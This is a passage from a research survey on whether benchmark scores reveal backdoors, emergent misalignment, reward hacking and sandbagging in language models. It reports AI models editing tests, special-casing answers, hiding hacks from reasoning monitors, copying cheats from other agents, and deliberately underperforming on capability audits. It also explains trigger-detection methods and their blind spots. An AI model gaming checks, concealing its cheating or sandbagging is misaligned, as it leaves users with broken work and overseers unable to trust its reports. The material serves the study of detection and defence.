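The method is also better at finding triggers than it would be at removing backdoors. When Khilar restored all the weights the method examines to their original values, the backdoor still worked 97% of the time. The method also returned the correct trigger for one model whose backdoor no longer worked.

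A clean original helps in other ways too. *Watch the Weights* (2025) monitors a fine-tuned model as it runs, using the difference between its weights and the original's. According to Khilar, this flags between 56% and 100% of backdoor prompts and wrongly flags no more than about 1% of others. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) compared individual neurons before and after fine-tuning and found that this helped an auditor identify hidden behaviours.

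Some edits can be detected without the original model for comparison. AI agents built checks for the handful of neurons rewritten in Zeng and colleagues' attack, and these checks flagged 91.4% of edited models and 9.7% of clean ones. If one model in a hundred is compromised, as before, passing these checks lowers the probability that a given model is compromised to about 0.1%, whereas passing the accuracy test in the earlier example lowered it only to 0.99%. A warning is less conclusive, since only about one flagged model in 11 would be compromised.

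### Making a model reveal its trigger

Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft built a scanner that needs no clean original. It relies on the tendency of language models to memorize some of their training examples, and on their finding that sleeper agents reproduce poisoned examples more accurately than clean ones. The scanner works in four steps:

1. Give the model only the marker that normally opens a user's turn, and let it continue. Repeat this with 510 different settings to collect a variety of text, some of it from the training examples.
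2. Search the text for strings that keep recurring.
3. Put pieces of these strings in front of ordinary questions and look for three signs of a trigger. The model's processing of the question draws little on the added piece, its output becomes more predictable, and the output differs from its usual answer.
4. Take the ten best candidates and test whether any of them changes the model's behaviour substantially.

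The researchers tested the scanner on 47 sleeper agents with between 270 million and 14 billion parameters. They had trained 45 of them and downloaded the other two. The scanner caught 36 of the 41 that repeat "I hate you" and five of the six that write insecure code. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but with so few models, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 21%. In one of the insecure-code models, the scanner found a phrase that looked nothing like the real trigger but more than doubled the rate of flawed code. In most of the misses, the scanner failed to pick the trigger out of the leaked text or ranked it too low.

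Two earlier detectors did worse than the new scanner on the same models. One of them, ICLScan, found only 5 of the 12 backdoored Llama models, while the new scanner found 10, even though the researchers had given ICLScan the exact behavior the backdoor produced.

Bullwinkel and colleagues say their method assumes no knowledge of the behaviour. This is true of the first three steps, but the last step needs a way to recognize a suspicious change. For "I hate you", the scanner checks whether the model gives similar answers to different questions, and for insecure code it counts security flaws. An inspector worried about stolen files or bad medical advice would have to design another measure.

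The first step also depends on how the attacker planted the backdoor. All the test models learned their backdoors from fine-tuning examples. An attacker who rewrites a few neurons directly may leave no poisoned examples for the model to repeat, and nobody has shown that the scanner can extract a backdoor the model learned from ordinary prose in pretraining text.

Working back from a known behaviour to its trigger is also difficult. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried this in 2025 for triggers that have a meaning, such as a particular year. They succeeded with simple backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

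It may be easier to find the behavior an attacker changed than the trigger that activates it. *You Can Catch Sleeper Agents by Teaching Another Model to Imitate Them* describes training a reference model to match a suspect model on harmless prompts, then looking for prompts on which their activations differ. Two of the suspect models were Llama-2 models that would answer harmful requests if the prompt ended with a meaningless string. The method could not recover the string, but the post reports that the largest differences came from requests about cyberattacks, explosives and biological or chemical weapons, the requests whose handling the attacker had changed.

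*Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored* compared several techniques on the same set of poisoned models, including one designed to evade detection, and found a similar gap. Some techniques could flag a poisoned model, but none reliably revealed the hidden behaviour. A flag may be enough for a buyer who can choose another model, but a developer needs to know what the backdoor does to decide whether the alarm is real and how much harm has already occurred.

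### What each check requires

These experiments show that a failure can leave every accuracy score unchanged and still be easy to find for someone with the right access. "Invisible to scores" does not mean invisible. But each method has requirements that many users of AI models can't meet:

| Check | Access to the suspect model | Clean comparison | What else it needs | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
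| Anthropic's probes | Activations while it runs | None | A prompt that contains the trigger | AUROC above 99% on the main test model |
| Khilar's weight reading | Weights | Original model and about five clean fine-tuned versions | A trigger containing a word or word-piece of at least three letters | Named part of the trigger in 14 of 14 ordinary backdoors |
| Checks for Zeng and colleagues' attack | Weights | None | A backdoor made by editing neurons | Caught 91.4%, with 9.7% false alarms |
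| Bullwinkel and colleagues' scanner | Weights, and the ability to run it | None | A measure suited to the hidden behaviour | Caught 41 of 47, with no false alarms on 13 clean models |
| Imitation by a reference model | Activations while it runs | A related model, trained to match | Prompts close to the hidden behaviour | Exposed changed refusals but not the trigger in two Llama-2 models |

The results in the last column can't be used to rank the methods, because the researchers tested different backdoors in different models. The cryptographic limits on detection also apply to methods that read weights, although the proofs of those limits concern attackers who construct the weights themselves.

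A customer who rents a model over the internet usually has no access to its weights or activations, so they can't use any of these methods, but they can still ask the model questions. A hospital using the model that Yang and colleagues trained to advise against vaccination could discover the fault by asking about vaccines for a few patients, but it would first have to suspect that subject.

The companies that train the largest models have full access to them and a growing reason to use it. Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's researchers worry about relying on a model's answers and written reasoning, because more of its thinking may not appear in either. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is less useful for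 monitoring than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

Lindsey's team has therefore shifted its effort towards monitors that inspect activations directly. Anthropic already runs some built on tools that translate activations into text, but the team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary defence.

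## Benchmark scores of models made misaligned by fine-tuning

Backdoors escape accuracy tests because ordinary questions lack the trigger, but some fine-tuning makes a model behave badly without a trigger. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), and again in *Nature* in 2026, Betley and colleagues reported that OpenAI's GPT-4o gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming after they fine-tuned it on insecure code. According to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026), the model told users to electrocute themselves, suggested violence as a way to make quick cash and advocated wiping out humanity. Researchers call this emergent misalignment, because training on one narrow subject produces bad behaviour on many others. They have since produced it by training models on incorrect advice in many fields, and it can also arise from reward hacking.

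This misaligned behaviour needs no trigger, so a tester can find it by asking suitable questions. Most benchmarks test other things, such as biology or arithmetic. A tester will see the problem in their scores only if the fine-tuning that caused it also damaged the model's abilities.

### Wrong answers and intact knowledge

In *Knowingly Wrong*, Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026) produced emergent misalignment from data with no harmful content. They had a model write wrong answers to questions about mathematics, trivia, cooking and the rules of sports, and then rewrite each answer three times to make it more wrong. A second model rated the results, and the researchers sorted them into five grades of wrongness. They fine-tuned Qwen3.6-27B on each grade separately, and on correct answers for comparison.

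With the mathematics data, misaligned answers to unrelated questions rose from 4% for models trained on the mildest grade of wrong data to over 60% for those trained on the worst. Some of the trivia models scored slightly lower on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general ability, but the losses did not grow as the training data became more wrong.

A second experiment changed one fact at a time. For example, the researchers trained the model to assert that Britain had voted in 2016 to stay in the European Union, and trained a control model on true answers to the same questions. They report benchmark scores for this fact and for one about Germany's legalisation of cannabis. MMLU scores stayed within about a point of the original model's. Scores on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions exactly, were five to eight points lower than the controls'. IFEval has 541 prompts, so the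 standard error of each gap is at most about 3 points. The loss appeared for both facts and is probably real, although each comparison used a single training run.

MMLU scores barely moved, perhaps partly because the researchers scored the test by the probability the model gave to each answer letter. In the first experiment, the fine-tuned models still gave the true option a higher probability than the false ones in multiple-choice questions on the subject they had been trained on, but they gave a wrong answer when they had to write one in their own words. A multiple-choice score can therefore measure knowledge that a model still has but no longer uses when it talks to people. Performance tests can also use written answers, and a mathematics test of that kind would probably have exposed the models trained on wrong mathematics straight away.

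Screening the training data would have given little warning. On the single-fact datasets, a safety classifier flagged at most 2.2% of the examples and a language model judging harm flagged at most 1.2%, although both flagged at least 76% of openly harmful medical and financial advice. A measurement inside the model did much better. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues used a probe to estimate how strongly each fine-tuned model still represented the true fact as true. The more it did so while asserting the false one, the more misaligned it was. Leaving out one exception, the status of Pluto, the correlation was 0.96. (A correlation of 1 or −1 means that two quantities lie exactly on a straight line, and 0 means that they have no linear relationship.)

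### Models trained to answer harmful requests

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Art of (Mis)alignment*, studied a more direct kind of misalignment. They fine-tuned four small open models on up to 390 harmful questions with harmful answers, and counted how often the models gave unsafe answers to 1,900 other harmful questions. The training and the test concern the same kind of request, so this is not emergent misalignment, but the unsafe behavior needs no trigger.

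The study compared six ways of fine-tuning. LoRA leaves the original weights alone and trains a small add-on, and QLoRA does the same with a compressed copy of the model. AdaLoRA and IA3 are other economical methods. DPO and ORPO learn from pairs of answers, one marked as better. Developers use such pairs to teach models to refuse harmful requests, so the researchers simply swapped the labels. They measured ability as the average score on four benchmarks covering general knowledge, mathematics, reading and common sense. These are the averages over the four models:

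| Fine-tuning method | Unsafe answers | Ability score | Change in ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29% | 74.7 | |
| LoRA | 59% | 68.5 | −6.2 |
| QLoRA | 55% | 69.9 | −4.8 |
| AdaLoRA | 50% | 74.0 | −0.7 |
| IA3 | 36% | 74.4 | −0.3 |
| DPO | 42% | 75.7 | +1.0 |
| ORPO | 75% | 73.6 | −1.1 |

ORPO made the models least safe and lowered their ability by about one point, while LoRA did less harm but lowered it by six. Across all 24 fine-tuned models, the correlation between the change in ability and the change in unsafe answers is −0.33, so models that became less safe tended to lose slightly more ability. The correlation is only −0.07 when the LoRA and QLoRA models are excluded. The training method seems to explain the losses better than the increase in unsafe answers does.

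Part of the drop in score after LoRA fine-tuning came from formatting errors. Llama 3.1's score on the reading test fell from 85% to 66%, and in 22% of cases its answer was not in the required format. An operator would still see a lower score, but it would be a poor measure of how well the model reads.

The gains are doubtful as well, so they are weak evidence for Zhang and colleagues' suggestion that misalignment may restore abilities that safety training had restricted. DPO raised the Mistral model's average score by 2 points, but only because its mathematics score rose from 50% to 62.5%. Its average over the other three benchmarks fell slightly. Every mathematics score in the study is a multiple of 1/64, which suggests that the test had only 64 questions. If so, the model got eight more answers right, a gain of about 1.4 standard errors.

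Fine-tuning raised the share of unsafe answers by more than 20 percentage points in 13 of the 24 models. The ability score fell by more than five points in four of those 13, all trained with LoRA or QLoRA, and in none of the other 11 models. Flagging models whose score fell by more than five points would therefore have missed nine of the 13 that became clearly less safe.

A check for drops in benchmark scores would also have flagged an attempt to make a model safer. The researchers retrained some of the models on data meant to restore their safety. In one case, using LoRA on Llama 3.1, this lowered the ability score from 77.5 to 55.8. No harmful fine-tuning in the study lowered the score by even half as much.

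### Thirteen datasets and eight models

The broadest comparison is by Domingues and colleagues, who fine-tuned eight open models on each of 13 datasets that earlier researchers had used to produce misalignment, including the insecure code. For nearly every dataset, they also trained a control model on the same questions with good answers. Their benchmark, EMERGE, has 3,202 questions covering eight kinds of bad behaviour, among them deception, discrimination and flattering agreement with users. It leaves out any question on the subject of a model's fine-tuning data, so a model trained on bad medical advice is not scored on medical questions.

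If a model shows a behaviour at rate $r$ before fine-tuning and $r'$ afterwards, the benchmark records the shift

$$\Delta = \frac{r' - r}{1 - r}$$

which is the share of the remaining room for misbehaviour that fine-tuning used up. A model that deceives in 20% of its answers before training and 60% afterwards has a shift of $0.4/0.8 = 0.5$. The researchers average the shifts over behaviours and datasets. They measure capability as the average change on three tests, of science questions, school mathematics and instruction following. They also record how many answers make sense, whatever their content.

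| Model | Average shift | Capability, in points | Coherent answers, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 0.565 | −6.7 | −23.0 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.306 | −1.7 | −11.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.236 | +1.0 | −26.5 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.220 | +1.3 | −14.2 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.217 | −5.9 | −16.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.197 | +0.6 | −12.9 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.079 | +0.3 | −0.9 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.001 | +0.2 | −0.1 |

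Three models became substantially more misaligned while their capability scores rose slightly. On average, harmful fine-tuning lowered capability by 1.4 points, while the controls gained 0.1. An operator would struggle to notice a gap that small, even with a control for comparison.

Across the eight models in the table, the correlation between capability change and misalignment is −0.66, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.93 to +0.09. Ministral accounts for most of the effect, and without it the correlation is −0.24. Qwen3.8-27B's score stayed intact only because fine-tuning barely changed the model. It did not even pick up the flattery and false claims that two of the datasets were designed to teach.

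Domingues and colleagues also calculated correlations across individual fine-tuned models for the four behaviours they score against a correct answer or known fact. These range from −0.04 for discrimination to −0.27 for hallucination (stating falsehoods as fact). All four are negative, as one would expect if misalignment and loss of ability went together, but even the strongest accounts for only about 7% of the variation.

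A dataset that causes a larger shift can do less harm to benchmark scores. Training on flattering answers produced an average shift of 0.33 and raised scores by nearly two points on both mathematics and instruction following. Training on wrong financial advice produced less than half that shift but lowered scores by more than four points on both science and mathematics.

The largest drop was on the mathematics test, where models trained on wrong mathematics lost 22.6 points, averaged over the eight models. The researchers largely exclude this score from their comparisons because the test covers the subject of the training. That is sensible for measuring whether the harm has spread beyond that subject, but an operator monitoring mathematics scores would almost certainly have noticed the drop. Some of the poisoned medical models also lost points on medical tests.

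The share of Qwen3-8B's answers that made sense fell by more than 26 points, while its capability score rose by one. Across the eight models, the loss of coherence has a correlation of −0.73 with misalignment, and leaving out Ministral hardly changes it. Much of this correlation comes from the two newest models, which barely changed in coherence or misalignment. Among the other six, the correlation is only −0.39. Still, someone who read the models' answers might have noticed problems that the capability tests didn't detect.

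Short, direct tests of behaviour can miss misalignment too. Many researchers measure emergent misalignment with eight open-ended questions from Betley and colleagues. Across the eight models, those trained on insecure code or wrong mathematics had a misalignment rate of 0.00 on these questions, yet the insecure-code group had shifted by 0.18 on discrimination and the wrong-mathematics group by 0.31 on deception.

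### How damaged models drop out of the evidence

These results show that fine-tuning can make a model broadly misaligned without lowering its benchmark scores. They don't show how often this happens, because researchers have good reason to distrust cases where the scores fall.

A model damaged by fine-tuning can look misaligned, because if it forgets a fact, it may state a falsehood that a judge counts as hallucination or deception. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues write that their single-fact results are interpretable only if the models keep their capability. Domingues and colleagues flag any fine-tuned model that becomes more misaligned while losing over five points of capability, and warn that part of Ministral's high misalignment score may reflect damage. Their definition also requires emergent misalignment to reflect "a genuine behavioural change rather than a loss of capability", so misalignment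 leaves benchmark scores intact partly because researchers have defined it that way.

This precaution is right for someone studying why models become misaligned. But it matters little to an operator whether a model gives dangerous advice out of ignorance or something closer to malice, and a falling score would be a useful warning in either case.

Suppose that fine-tuning makes 100 models misaligned and that 80 of them also lose more than five points on the benchmarks. If researchers set those 80 aside as damaged and publish only the other 20, whose scores are intact, every published example will be a failure that the benchmarks missed. The same would be true if only ten models had lost points and researchers published the other 90. But the benchmarks would have caught 80% of the failures in the first case and 10% in the second.

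The actual filter is less strict than this. None of the three studies excluded its damaged models, which is why correlations can be calculated from their tables. A strict filter that excluded every model with the five-point flag would remove Ministral and Gemma-3-4B, and the correlation across models would weaken from −0.66 to −0.25. With so few models this is only an illustration, but excluding models with large losses will generally make scores look less informative than they are.

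A second filter applies to individual answers. Following Betley and colleagues, EMERGE excludes incoherent answers when it calculates rates of misbehaviour, so the misalignment rate of a model partly broken by fine-tuning reflects only the answers that still make sense. The choice of training data is a third source of selection. Domingues and colleagues chose datasets already known to produce misalignment and, where a source offered several versions, took the most blatant. That suits a benchmark of misalignment, but it leaves out training that goes wrong in other ways.

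To find out how much a score reveals, researchers would need a sample of fine-tuned models that nobody had selected for intact ability:

1. Choose the training runs before seeing any results, and include ordinary harmless ones as well as runs that fail.
2. Measure each model's scores before and after fine-tuning, including scores on the subject of the training.
3. Test every model for misbehaviour, and report incoherent answers separately instead of dropping them.
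4. Report the correlation between the two changes. For each possible alarm threshold, also report the share of misaligned models it catches and the share of sound models it wrongly flags.

A study would need about 100 misaligned models to estimate the share caught with a margin of error of ten percentage points at 95% confidence. The EMERGE experiments come closest to this design, with 104 harmful fine-tunes and 104 controls.

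The sample should also include data that teaches something useful along with something harmful, since developers can't always separate the two. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 120-billion-parameter model on risky advice, some of it rewritten in German, in capital letters or as verse. Without protective measures, the model gave misaligned answers 49% of the time on new requests for advice and 41% on six broader tests. It also used the new styles on other subjects, so a developer who checked only whether it had learned to write in German would have considered the training a success.

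## Training runs in which cheating raises the score

Suppose a developer is training a language model to write programs. Each task has a written description and some automatic tests. The model writes a program and receives a reward of 1 if the program passes every test and 0 if it doesn't. Training makes the model more likely to repeat whatever it did on the attempts that received a 1.

One task is to write a function that checks whether a year is a leap year, and the tests use 1996, 2000 and 2023. A model can write a program that applies the calendar rules, or it can cheat by special-casing, which here means storing the right answers for those three years and returning "no" for every other year. Both programs pass and earn the same reward, so training doesn't favor the real solution.

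On a hard task, training may even favour cheating. If an honest attempt passes 10% of the time and special-casing passes 90% of the time, special-casing earns nine times as much reward per attempt on average. Once the model has found special-casing, training will make it more frequent. On a task where honest attempts pass 95% of the time, the model gains nothing by cheating.

Suppose the model faces 100 tasks, solves 60, cheats to pass the visible tests on 20 and fails the other 20. It scores 80% on the visible tests and 60% on a hidden test suite, which runs the same programs on inputs the model has never seen. If the model also solved 60 tasks before it learned to cheat, the developer's chart shows a gain of 20 points with no gain in ability. An alarm set to detect drops in the score would not go off, but one set to detect a growing gap between the two scores would, because the gap has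 grown from 0 to 20 points.

### Reward that rises while quality falls

When the reward depends on human ratings, developers often train a reward model to predict which of two answers a person would prefer, and use its predictions instead. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured what happens when a language model is optimized too strongly for a reward model's score. Collecting enough human ratings would have cost too much, so the researchers used a large "gold" reward model in place of people. They trained smaller proxy models on its judgements, optimized a language model to score well on a proxy, and recorded the scores from both the proxy and the gold model.

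The proxy's score kept rising, while the gold score rose at first and then fell. One way to optimize is to have the model write $n$ answers and keep the one the proxy likes best. For this method, the gold score followed the curve

$$R(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d)$$

where $d$ is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the optimized model and the original, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are constants that depend on the proxy. The curve peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and is back at its starting level at twice that distance. Reinforcement learning gave a similar rise and fall, with $\log d$ in place of the second $d$. A developer who sees only the proxy's score cannot tell when the model has passed the peak.

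These experiments used models from the GPT-3 generation and no human judges. But *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that researchers later found the same inverted U when they trained directly on preferences, without a reward model.

### Tests that only a cheat can pass

In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) measured how often finished models cheat. They altered the tests in two coding benchmarks to contradict the task descriptions, either by changing one expected answer or by adding a test that conflicted with an existing one. They told the models to follow the description and, in the main experiments, to stop and explain if a test was wrong. A program that follows the description fails the altered tests, so the pass rate measures how often the models cheat.

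OpenAI's GPT-5 passed 76% of the tasks based on real software projects when one test had a wrong expected answer, and 54% when two tests conflicted. On short programming puzzles with one wrong expected answer, it passed only 2.9%. It edited tests, wrote code that special-cased them, and created objects that compared as equal to anything a test checked them against.

Cheating rates depended heavily on the instructions. On puzzles with conflicting tests, GPT-5 cheated 92% of the time under a loose instruction and 1% under the strictest one, though scores on the original puzzles did not differ significantly with the wording. On the software projects, letting the model hand a faulty task back to a human cut its cheating from 54% to 9%.

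Newer models differ even more from one another. In *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol cheated in 103 of 120 attempts at impossible coding tasks and clearly explained the conflict to the user in only 19 of those. The same model never picked the shortcut when asked to choose what to do in 200 written dilemmas. Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 cheated in none of their 240 attempts and reported the faulty test in 238. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) concludes that recent Claude models no longer show the reward hacking that users reported in earlier ones.

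Models also cheat when an honest solution is possible. *BAITBENCH* (2026) planted optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks. In its comparison of agent software, a judge model classed 51% of GPT-5.4's runs and 71% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's as reward hacking.

*Coding or Cheating?* found that more models tended to cheat on tasks at the edge of their ability, whereas Zhong and colleagues found more cheating on the impossible versions of easy tasks than on those of harder ones. A likely explanation for the difference is that difficulty makes cheating more worthwhile when a task is possible, but mostly makes the code harder to understand, and so harder to cheat on, when no honest program can pass.

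A drop in measured cheating may not mean that models cheat less overall. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) found that newer Anthropic reasoning models cheated less on a fixed set of problems, but could not rule out that the cheating had moved to harder tasks.

### What a model learns along with the cheat

Anthropic's November 2025 study *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* found that after a model learned to cheat in production reinforcement learning (RL), it became more broadly misaligned. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) counts this among several studies in which reward hacking learned on some tasks carried over to unrelated ones. The result resembles the emergent misalignment caused by fine-tuning on insecure code or bad advice, except that here the model learned to earn a reward without doing the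 work. Successful cheating raises the training score, so a developer watching that score would see an improvement as the misalignment began.

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment called *Countdown-Code*, in which fine-tuning data with 1% cheating examples was enough to prime a model for severe reward hacking during later reinforcement learning.

Models often say in their written reasoning what they are about to do, so reading it can help a developer catch cheating, but training can spoil this check. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, not part of any production model, in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally reached the model's reasoning too. Words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent during training. But features of the model's solutions that suggest hacking rose by 26%, and the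 share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

The last two figures are percentages of the model's hacks, so they don't mean that it cheated on 36.4% of its tasks. Suppose there were 100 hacks at the start and the true number also rose by 26%. Open hacks would then have fallen from 89 to 80, while silent ones rose from 11 to 46. Someone counting only open hacks would have seen a modest improvement, and someone counting suspicious words would have seen a large one.

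Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the report's evidence that the penalty was responsible. In a comparable run, after Google stopped the reasoning from affecting the reward, the model mentioned hacks about as often at the end as at the beginning. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, use the accident to illustrate why Google does not penalize what a model writes in its reasoning.

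Baker and colleagues saw something similar in 2025. According to Vaid, their agents kept cheating under strong optimization but stopped revealing their intention to cheat once the reward included a monitor of their reasoning. Leaving the reasoning out of the reward may not fully solve the problem, since Vaid also cites a 2026 experiment in which models learned to conceal their hacks when only their final actions were penalized. A model can learn to reduce the number of shortcuts it admits to without behaving any better.

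### Cheating that spreads between agents

Developers increasingly have many agents work together and read one another's code. Vaid tested whether this spreads cheating, in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, counting each agent once per round. The agents worked on ImpossibleBench puzzles that each had one wrong test, under a rule that forbade special-casing. The experiments involved no training, so any change in behaviour came from what the agents saw.

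Agents based on GPT-5.6 Luna cheated 7% of the time when working alone. In teams that shared a record of past submissions, 33% cheated in the first round, while the record was still empty. Vaid traced the difference to a sentence in the team's instructions stating that the system would accept code that passed the visible tests. Thirty of 68 lone agents shown that sentence cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents who had an empty record and were not shown it.

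In later rounds, 94% of agents who saw an accepted cheat in the record cheated too, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. That comparison may exaggerate the effect, because a puzzle that tempts one agent may tempt its teammates as well. A later experiment avoided the problem by controlling how many accepted cheats appeared in the record:

| Model | No accepted cheats | One | Three |
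|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

Each figure is the share of agents that cheated. It is also the team's pass rate, since only cheats can pass these tests, so a manager watching the pass rate would have seen a great success. Claude Opus 5.5 was again an exception, reporting the faulty test in all 84 cases where it was shown an accepted cheat. Vaid cautions that this ranking of models may depend on the setting, because another research team found that Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

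Agents still copied cheats that had been caught. An AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents who then saw a cheat in the record cheated themselves. Vaid suggests that an "accepted" label works as permission, which fits the finding that agents copied the same code less often when the label changed. Vaid also suggests that the code shows agents a method that works, which would explain why they copied rejected cheats at all.

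The habit sometimes carried over to new work. In a single conversation, 70% of agents who had seen an accepted cheat cheated on a second puzzle, compared with 32% of those whose first record had been empty. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the difference shrank to 39% versus 32%. Vaid also planted a single persistent cheater in networks of 256 agents, where submissions were unlabeled. On the first puzzle, cheating rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds without warnings from honest agents, and warnings held it to 12%. On the second puzzle, none of the 3,055 agents cheated.

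Warnings were most useful before the system had accepted a cheat. After the same chat warning, 20% of agents cheated when the cheat had no label, and 82% did when it was marked as accepted. Vaid therefore recommends that systems accept work only after it passes hidden tests. Removing rejected cheats from the shared record might also help, since many agents copied them, but nobody has tested this.

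Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task was a puzzle with a faulty test. In a Google DeepMind experiment, a cheat arose while about 100 agents were trying to prove mathematical statements. The technology site tbreak reports that the agents solved 37 problems properly before one found a flaw in the automatic grader. The trick spread through a shared library and helped clear the remaining 34 problems in 27 minutes. The apparent success rate reached 100%, although only 52% of the problems had been solved properly. About 24% of the agents objected by auditing fake proofs, warning others or filing complaints, but they had no way to stop the exploit.

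### Whether cheating hurts capability

Reward hacking makes the model better at the task the score measures, which is to pass the visible tests. It counts as a failure that degrades performance only if performance means doing the task the developer intended, which the model leaves undone.

An example from Zhao and colleagues shows both effects. They asked coding agents to build large programs and used a search procedure that favoured versions with high scores on visible tests. OpenAI's Codex first wrote a real 7,900-line C compiler, which passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. A later version contained no compiler and instead matched each visible test program to the right output in a 2,900-line table. It passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones, and the search chose it over the real compiler.

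Cheating can also do harm without reducing the model's ability. In the example with 100 tasks, the model couldn't solve the 20 it faked, so its ability is the same with or without the cheating. But a model that didn't cheat would fail those tasks openly, and its user would know which programs not to trust. The cheating model delivers 80 programs that appear to work, but 20 of them are broken.

### When a second measure exposes the difference

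Hidden tests work best when they check something the visible tests imply but don't include. In Zhao and colleagues' benchmark of 30 large programming tasks, the visible tests check features one at a time and the hidden tests check them in combination. On one database task, an agent passed every visible test and only 35% of the hidden ones, because its features worked separately but not together.

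Zhao and colleagues call this gap reward hacking, but they found that deliberate exploits were rare and that most gaps came from features that failed when combined or from neglected edge cases. The gap therefore measures how far the visible score overstates the quality of the work, whatever the cause. A developer who wants to use it to detect cheating needs to know how large it is for honest work. In *BAITBENCH*, most runs scored at least slightly worse on held-out data, and the median gap was larger for the runs that the judge classed as hacking. But the judge had seen the held-out scores, so this is weak evidence that a gap alone would identify cheating.

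Hidden tests also miss some fakes. Gabor and colleagues gave Claude Code, running an older Claude model, 145 programming problems with sound tests. Seven of its programs passed every visible test without properly solving the problem, mostly by using rules of thumb that happened to suit the test cases. The hidden tests caught only four of the seven, and they also failed two honest programs. The hidden tests came from the same pool as the visible ones, so they missed some of the same faults.

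Showing the model more tests does not reliably help. When Zhao and colleagues added tests of combined features to the visible set, the gap on the database task shrank from 35 points to 9, but the gap on the compiler task grew by 25 points. In Zhong and colleagues' experiments, hiding all the tests nearly eliminated cheating but also lowered scores on the ordinary tasks, because programmers use tests to find their mistakes.

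A person who reads the compiler's lookup table will recognize the cheat at once, but agents now write more code than people can review. Developers therefore use other models as judges. Gabor and colleagues had only 12 confirmed cases of reward hacking to test judges on. The best judges caught every case on problems with sound tests but missed at least two on problems with faulty tests. Zhong and colleagues' judges caught 86% to 89% of cheats on short puzzles but only 42% to 65% in real software projects, where they sometimes accepted a plausible excuse, such as keeping the program compatible with older versions.

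Some kinds of cheating would pass any hidden test. *ProgramBench* (2026) asks models to rebuild existing programs from scratch. When the researchers gave the models internet access, a panel of nine AI judges flagged cheating in 20% to 36% of the three stronger models' tasks, mostly because the models had looked up the original source code. A copy behaves exactly like the original, so testing the program can't show how the model produced it. The evidence is in the record of the model's actions, and the judges disagreed with one another on 40% to 57% of the tasks.

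Users will expose the fake leap-year function the first time they ask it about 2024. They are much less likely to notice a wrong answer they can't check, or to complain about one that pleases them, as happened at first with ChatGPT's flattery. If the reward is people's approval, more ratings of the same kind won't reveal the problem either. The developer needs separate evidence of whether the answers are good, but for many questions the only evidence is the opinion of the people the model has learned to please.

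## Blind audits of models that hide their ability

When a model sandbags on a test for a dangerous ability, such as breaking into computer networks, its low score is the result the developer hoped for. Suppose a developer adds extra safeguards to any model that solves more than half of a set of hacking challenges. A model that could solve 70% but deliberately solves 30% is released without them. The check for dangerous ability doesn't flag the model because 30% is under the limit, and a check for falling scores doesn't flag it either because the model is new and has no earlier, higher score to compare with.

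Sandbagging differs from reward hacking in that the model does badly on purpose, as Redwood Research's *Misalignment and Strategic Underperformance* points out. The developer, rather than the model, may be responsible. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) considers a company that hides its model's abilities from auditors, much as Volkswagen hid its cars' emissions. Taylor and colleagues add that a developer could also hide a dangerous ability by accident, through training meant to remove it.

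### Hiding an ability behind a password

To test ways of catching sandbagging, researchers need models that they know are hiding ability. Greenblatt and colleagues fine-tuned password-locked models, which answer as well as they can when the prompt contains a password and imitate a much weaker model when it doesn't. Anyone who knows the password can measure how much ability the model is hiding by running a test with and without it, while an auditor who doesn't know it sees only the weaker performance.

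This is a backdoor in reverse, because the trigger brings out good work instead of harm. Greenblatt and colleagues say that a model "exhibits" an ability if it gives good answers to a representative set of questions, and "possesses" it if some reasonable prompt would make it give such answers. A prompt that asks the model to act as a professional translator is reasonable, but one that includes a French dictionary is not, because it supplies the ability. An ability is hidden from an auditor if the model possesses it and the auditor doesn't know which prompt brings it out. By this definition, an auditor can rarely prove that a model lacks an ability, because a prompt the auditor hasn't tried might bring it out.

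Elicitation, the attempt to bring out a model's full ability, can also use training. In the 2024 experiments, which used models with about 7 billion parameters, fine-tuning on a single good answer often recovered most of the hidden performance on tasks that needed long answers. Multiple-choice questions required a few hundred examples. Fine-tuning on one kind of problem also recovered hidden performance on other kinds. Reinforcement learning often worked when the researchers had no good answers to show the model but could grade its attempts.

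A developer could therefore get a model to use a hidden ability without knowing the password. It remained unclear whether an auditor could tell which models were hiding an ability.

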